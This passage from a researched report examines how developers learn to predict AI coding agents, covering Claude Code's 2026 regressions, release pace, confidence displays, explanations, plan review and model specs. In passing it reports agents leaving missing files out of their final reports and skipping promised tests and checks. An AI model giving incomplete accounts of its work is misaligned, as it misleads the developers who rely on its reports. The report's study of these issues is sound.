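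In spring 2026 the model itself was working normally, but Anthropic had changed the software around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

| Change to Claude Code | In force (2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The default level of reasoning fell from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool |
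| A new built-in instruction limited the length of Claude's messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell, by 3 percent in one test |

At least one of these changes was in force on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. A developer who started using Claude Code in late March might have concluded that Claude forgets its reasons whenever the user takes a lunch break. That conclusion would have been correct until the fix on 10 April. The instruction about length took effect on the day Opus 4.7 was released, so for the new model's first four days, Claude Code users couldn't separate its habits from the effects of the instruction.

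Anthropic announced the change to the default reasoning level in a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users left it at medium. Telling users about a change evidently doesn't ensure that they adjust to it. Anthropic couldn't have warned users about the bug because it didn't know the bug was there.

At least some users knew Claude's normal behaviour well enough to notice when the faults changed it. In both years users complained before Anthropic had found a cause, and its usual tests had missed the problems. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. But Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Some people always believe that a model has become worse, and nobody has counted how many complaints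 came from users whose sessions the faults had affected.

An individual developer would struggle to detect a small change by counting successes. If a tool's success rate fell from 90 to 87 percent, they would need results from about 1,800 tasks before the change and 1,800 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall with a standard statistical test. A new behavior, such as the tool repeating itself, is much easier to notice than a slightly higher failure rate.

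Models from companies other than Anthropic also change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Providers can point an existing name to an updated version. The paper also notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how often a single version gave different answers to a repeated question, and found rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. Without such a measurement, a user can easily confuse ordinary variation with an update.

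### A new model every eight weeks

Named versions also follow each other quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date each model may be retired. The release dates below are based on the assumption that each model came out exactly one year before that date, as Opus 4.7 did.

| Model | Released | Days until the next Opus | Earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 70 | 5 February 2027 |
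| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 42 | 16 April 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 57 | 28 May 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 60 | 24 July 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | No successor by early December | 22 September 2027 |

The average gap was 57 days. On the same assumption, Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet models came more slowly, with 133 days between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 and 90 days between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's pace was similar to that of the Opus line. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, based on the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

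In eight weeks, a developer can learn an agent's common behavior but not much about its rare failures. The students who used Copilot for a single project could describe some of its limits after ten days. A developer who gives an agent two database changes a week would see only 16 before the next model arrived. Even if all 16 went well, the developer could rule out only a failure rate above about 17 percent. At five sessions a day, a developer would need 150 days to reach the 750 sessions in Anthropic's records, which is longer than any two consecutive gaps in the table combined.

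Developers may not recover the time they spend learning a tool either. In the earlier comparison of two tools, a developer who needed N tasks to learn the more predictable one recovered that time after 1.8N tasks. At five tasks per working day, they would complete about 200 in the eight weeks before the next release, so they would recover the time by then only if they learned the tool within about 110 tasks. This assumes that each new model makes everything they have learned useless, which is surely too pessimistic.

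Developers also don't have to change models every eight weeks. Opus 4.6 was still available in early December 2026, ten months after its release, although four newer Opus models had come out by then. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is due to be retired on 22 January 2027, 60 days after Anthropic announced the date. A developer who switches only when a model is retired would have to change roughly once a year, but would go without improvements in the meantime and face a bigger change with each switch.

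Other parts of a coding tool can change while its model stays the same, as the changes to Claude Code showed. Moving to a newer model can also remove controls that made the old one easier to predict. From version 4.7 onwards, Claude models reject requests that set the temperature to anything other than its default, so developers who used temperature zero to reduce variation can't do so with these models. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a help page for people who miss an older model, suggests ways to adjust to the replacement but says they "can only go so far" towards recreating the original.

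### How much carries over?

Some of what developers have learned remains useful when the model changes. They keep their knowledge of the project, and many of the same tasks are probably difficult for successive models, since success in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* depended far more on the task than on the choice of model. A developer who has learned that large, loosely described changes are risky can probably expect the same of the next model, although it may succeed on more of them.

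Bansal and colleagues' experiment also supports this view for updates that introduce no new errors. Workers had learned to reject Marvin's advice on blue squares, and after an update limited its errors to small blue squares, they could avoid all of them by continuing to do so. They lost a few cents by rejecting correct advice on large blue squares until they noticed the improvement.

Users' behaviour suggests that they carry their expectations over to a new model. In Anthropic's records, the length of Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly across several releases, with no sign that users supervised each new model as if they had no experience with earlier ones. The records don't show whether users were right to do this. Workers who received Marvin's incompatible update also had expectations from before the update, and lost money because of them.

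Providers may help users' expectations carry over to a new model by adjusting the tool to it. Anthropic spends weeks before a release tuning Claude Code for the new model because, in its words, "each model behaves slightly differently". For example, Opus 4.7 tended to be wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic used training, prompts and product changes to make it briefer. That effort, which included the instruction about message length, made both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 worse at coding.

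Users' general knowledge of how agents work probably stays useful longer than their knowledge of a particular model's habits. No version of an agent can take account of a file it hasn't read, but the next round of training could remove its habit of always adding a test or always reporting when something has blocked it. The omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra's reports are a change of this kind.

When most knowledge carries over, the exceptions become harder to notice. In the worked example, the developer's old trust is still justified on 74 of the 80 tasks they don't check. If new tasks come in the same proportions, there is about an even chance that the first nine they leave unchecked will all be fine. If they are, the new model will seem like a better version of the old one, and the developer will have little reason to start checking again.

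## What helps users learn a model's behaviour faster?

A developer who learns only from experience needs many tasks to find a tool's weak spots, and may have to look for them again after an update. Toolmakers could speed up this learning by telling users how sure the model is, why it did something, what it is about to do or how its maker wants it to behave. They could also change the tool less often. Researchers have tested several of these ideas, but they have mostly measured users' trust, speed or confidence, and rarely how well users predict what the model will do.

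*Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers manage without such help. It draws on interviews in mid-2022 with 17 developers at a large technology company, all of whom had used GitHub Copilot. One was "pretty sure" that after doing something ten times Copilot would do it an eleventh, but ten good results in a row rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. Another had tried to break Copilot at the start to find its limits, which is probably a faster way to learn. A third found some early multi-line suggestions unhelpful and stopped reading them, so they wouldn't have noticed if the suggestions got better.

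### Showing where the tool is unsure

If a tool could accurately mark its own doubtful work, a newcomer would have a rough picture of its error boundary on the first day. Its confidence would have to be calibrated, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines as

Pr(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p

for every p from 0 to 1. Of all the results that the tool labels 80 percent, 80 percent should be right. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers often group results with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. But a tool that labels every task with its average success rate has no gap at all, so a useful display also has to give lower confidence to the tasks that fail.

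Agents' own estimates are a poor basis for such a display because they can be far too optimistic, as Kaddour and colleagues found. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that adjusting a model's confidence after training can partly correct this kind of error. It also notes that most earlier work compared confidence with performance on general tasks or with whether code worked, not whether it was secure. A display could therefore be well calibrated for whether code works and still give false reassurance about security flaws, which developers are unlikely to discover by using the code.

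Developers like the idea of seeing a model's confidence but find the numbers hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues showed 12 other developers mock-ups of three indicators: a confidence score for a whole suggestion, highlights on its doubtful parts, and a signal of how familiar the model was with the kind of code in a file. Several expected these to help them decide where to look. But one said that a suggestion with 20 percent confidence could still be "a win" if they had to change only five lines. Another worried that people would accept confident suggestions without thinking and reject good ones because the familiarity signal was low. The developers were responding to slides, because the researchers hadn't built a working version.

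*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested working highlights with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each participant had up to ten minutes to correct each of three short pieces of Python written by OpenAI's Codex model, all of which contained mistakes. One piece had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find the tokens likely to be changed, the researchers had asked nine other people to correct the same code, six for each piece, and highlighted whatever at least four of the six had edited.

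| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Participants were significantly faster with highlights based on edits than with highlights based on probability. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

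Low probability is a poor guide to mistakes because a model often has several good ways to continue, such as equally suitable names for a variable. In one of the three programs, a stray "0" spoiled every result. The highlights based on probability marked correct words such as `class` and `return` but not the "0", while the highlights based on edits marked only the "0".

The better highlights relied on corrections that six people had already made to the same code, and no such corrections exist for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that toolmakers could train a general version on records of how programmers edit suggestions. Highlights may also draw attention away from the rest of the code. Deleting the stray "0" was enough to pass the tests but left a mistake in an unusual case. Three of the nine people who saw the "0" highlighted submitted that incomplete fix, about the same share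 as in the other groups, but they did so sooner. The numbers are too small to show that the highlight made them careless. Even good highlights mainly help programmers check existing code faster, and nobody tested whether they help programmers predict the next suggestion.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a dashboard of each developer's own history with the tool, including which kinds of suggestion they accepted most often. This record could correct a developer's impression of the tool if it was based mostly on one bad session. But acceptance is an unreliable sign of correctness, so the dashboard would make the tool look better than it is at tasks where the developer had often accepted faulty code. Some participants found the statistics hard to interpret, and one feared that employers would use them to assess staff.

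### Explanations that help with the next case

An explanation helps a user predict a model if it states a rule that the model also follows in later answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether dolphins swim. The model says yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user will then expect it to say yes about starfish too. If it says no, the explanation has misled the user, even though the first answer was right.

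Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how often explanations help in this way. They had 18 models make judgements about health, business and ethics, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers scored the improvement as

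G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, G is 0.3, because the explanation has removed three-tenths of the errors. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

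However, between about 6 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

In one example from *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The misleading names had caused the error, and a developer who knew this could expect similar mistakes wherever names don't match what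 the code does.

An automated system found causes of a model's behaviour by changing a prompt, rerunning it many times and comparing the results, for about one or two dollars per investigation. Developers can do a smaller version by changing one thing in a request and running both versions several times. Looking for causes in the model's internal activations worked less well. Three tools that interpret those activations gave a predictor no advantage over reading the conversation alone.

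Models made the predictions in both studies, so the results show that explanations can contain useful information but not that people can use it. Studies of programmers have been less encouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, comments explaining AI-written assertions did not, overall, help people judge whether the assertions were correct. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that participants reported the most trust when given the fullest explanations, but followed the AI's recommendations most often when given moderate ones. Perhaps the fuller explanations gave reviewers more to disagree with. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether explanations helped people spot bad recommendations.

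### Reading the plan first

A developer can avoid some guesswork by asking the agent for a plan. Claude Code, Codex and other agents have a plan mode. In this mode, the agent reads the code and lists the changes it would make, and the developer can revise or approve the list before the agent edits anything. The plan could show the developer at the online shop, on the first day, that a new agent would tidy some neighbouring code while fixing the delivery charge. This works only if the developer reads the plan carefully and the agent follows it.

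Many developers don't read plans carefully. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply let plans through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

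The researchers then built Waypoint, which lists the agent's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria separately so that developers can comment on each. Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

| Result | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
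|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Trust in the planning tool (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the requested features. But after ordinary planning, agents neglected seven requests, six of which concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. A developer relying on those plans could have counted on a feature that passed the researchers' tests, but not on all the promised checks. The comparison is rough, because the requests came from only 13 people and differed in kind between the two tools. The developers also never saw the finished code, so they could not learn how far to rely on a plan.

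Agents depart from plans in ways that vary by model. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which four models fixed bugs under various instructions. The standard instructions contained a four-step plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code and validate the change. Their measure of compliance is

PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

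Coverage is the share of planned steps that the agent takes, order is the share it takes in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when it takes kinds of steps that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds and changes the code but never reproduces the bug or validates the fix scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

Devstral-small usually followed the planned order but added steps of its own, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. A developer could learn these habits and allow for them. Compliance with the plan was 13 percent lower on average on a harder set of tasks, so agents may be most likely to depart from a plan when developers most need to predict what they will do. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps improved compliance. These plans came from the agents' instructions, and an agent may not treat a plan it wrote for a user the same way.

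Outside programming, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people tend to believe a plan that looks reasonable. In the study, 248 participants used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The researchers scored how well participants' trust matched the quality of each plan, from 0 to 1. Scores were between 0.75 and 0.97 for the three tasks that began with good plans, but only 0.03 to 0.27 for the three with flawed ones, because many participants trusted those too. Letting people edit the plans didn't improve the match, and their edits made some good plans worse. Even with a top-rated plan, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't make a plausible plan any easier to judge.

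### Keeping the tool stable

Providers can also make users' knowledge last longer. If they adopted the fix Thinking Machines demonstrated, identical inputs would produce identical outputs at temperature zero. A developer who got a different result would then know the input had changed. But this wouldn't help them predict the effect of a new wording, and almost every real task is new in some respect.

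Developers can postpone a change of model by staying on a fixed version. Release notes can help them prepare if they describe the model's behaviour. The developer at the online shop would learn nothing useful from "better at coding", but would know to stop relying on the agent's final report after reading "less likely to mention missing files". Users also have to act on such warnings, and most Claude Code users didn't when Anthropic announced a lower default level of reasoning.

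Settings that restrict a tool can make it more predictable from the start. Wang and colleagues showed developers a control panel that could limit the timing and length of Copilot's suggestions. One participant said it would give them "concrete expectations of what is going to happen". Another imagined switching everything off, then trying one function at a time to learn what each did. Others warned that managing many settings could take more time than it saved.

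Developers can also keep their own set of test tasks and rerun them after each update. In the earlier example of an update, the new model failed on six of the 80 tasks that the developer had stopped checking. If they kept 20 test tasks of the same kinds, the chance that at least one would reveal a new error is

1 − (74/80)²⁰

or 79 percent. They would need 39 tasks for a 95 percent chance. At 6 minutes per check, 20 tasks take two hours, or less with automated tests. Without a warning, the update would cost the developer 400 extra minutes on every 100 tasks.

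A single failure after an update might be chance, since an unchanged agent's results can vary between runs. If a task succeeded five times out of five before the update and fails five times out of five afterwards, that is much stronger evidence that the update changed the agent's behaviour. The developer still has to work out which other tasks the new weakness affects.

Test tasks can also reveal changes in an agent's habits. The developer at the online shop could keep one task in which the file of sample orders is deliberately missing, and check whether the agent says so in its final report. A few runs might be enough to notice the kind of change OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 Astra's reports. There seems to be no published study of whether developers who keep such tasks predict their tools' behaviour better.

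### Published rules and values

Some companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec a formal framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution. These documents could help a developer predict whether an agent will ask before doing something risky or admit that it hasn't finished, even in situations the developer has never seen. Developers won't learn from them about specific weaknesses, such as an agent handling time zones badly.

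Whether the documents contain firm rules or general values may affect how well they help users predict a model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), rules offer "up-front transparency and predictability", make violations easier to identify, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. Anthropic nevertheless mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It argues that no list of rules covers every situation, and that a model that understands why a rule exists can apply it to cases the rule's writers never considered.

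Suppose an agent has a rule to ask before deleting any file. The developer at the online shop can confidently predict what it will do with a file of old orders, but not what it will do when emptying a database table, which the rule doesn't cover. A second agent asks in order to avoid permanent losses. It should also ask before emptying the table, and a developer who knows the reason can expect it to. But it might delete a temporary file it created without asking, which would surprise someone who expected it to ask every time.

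Values make new cases easier to predict only if the model and the user draw the same conclusions from them, and they may not. Vafa and colleagues found that after seeing one answer, people often wrongly predict what a model will do next, and GPT-5.2 acted against its own stated principle when the men and women changed places. Firm rules are safer for the few actions a developer most needs to predict, such as deleting data, if the rules clearly cover those actions.

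The published documents mix general principles with specific rules. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of Anthropic's document offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that it also contains definitions, examples, ranked priorities and absolute limits. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code that requires Microsoft's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That requirement would be easy to use for prediction. However, Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so it didn't show how the company's existing models behaved.

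A published document also helps users predict a model only as far as the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) turned companies' published documents into test cases and used language models to judge the responses. Anthropic's models followed their document most closely, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring an average of 84 percent on an earlier version of the constitution. If that score is a pass rate, someone who expected perfect compliance would have been wrong in about one test in six. OpenAI has since released its own tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence on how models behave and on what companies do to make them comply.

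A model that complied perfectly with its document could still be hard to predict if the document allowed many different responses. An agent that values being helpful could add a test to the delivery fix or leave the tests alone, and both would fit the document. No published study seems to have tested whether people predict a model better after reading one of these documents. To find out, researchers could show a document to half of a group of developers and ask everyone to predict what an agent will do in the same 20 situations. The document might help or hurt, since the descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses in Stringham and colleagues' study improved people's predictions on some subjects and worsened them on others.

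### Feeling sure without predicting better

An aid can do harm if it raises users' confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured both in 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Random guessing would have given about 50 percent.

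Explanations helped most when they contained a criterion that applied directly to the second question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. In one example, the model's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to predict the model's answer about police officers incorrectly.

When language models rather than people made the predictions, explanations improved predictive accuracy by about 15 to 31 percentage points on average. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those for people, because the language models also worked with explanations from two models besides GPT-4. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that people will benefit as much as the language models did in Mayne and colleagues' study.

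Fifteen of the 16 developers who used Waypoint said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but the group did no better on a three-question comprehension quiz than after ordinary planning. A quiz that short could have missed a real improvement. Students who took a class on how Copilot works also felt much better able to predict what it would do, but nobody tested whether their predictions had improved.

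Extra confidence can lead developers to check less. Suppose a tool gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong, and explanations make a developer confident enough to check only 50 tasks instead of all 100. Under the earlier assumptions about checking and missed errors, the developer breaks even only if those 50 tasks include 17 of the 20 errors.
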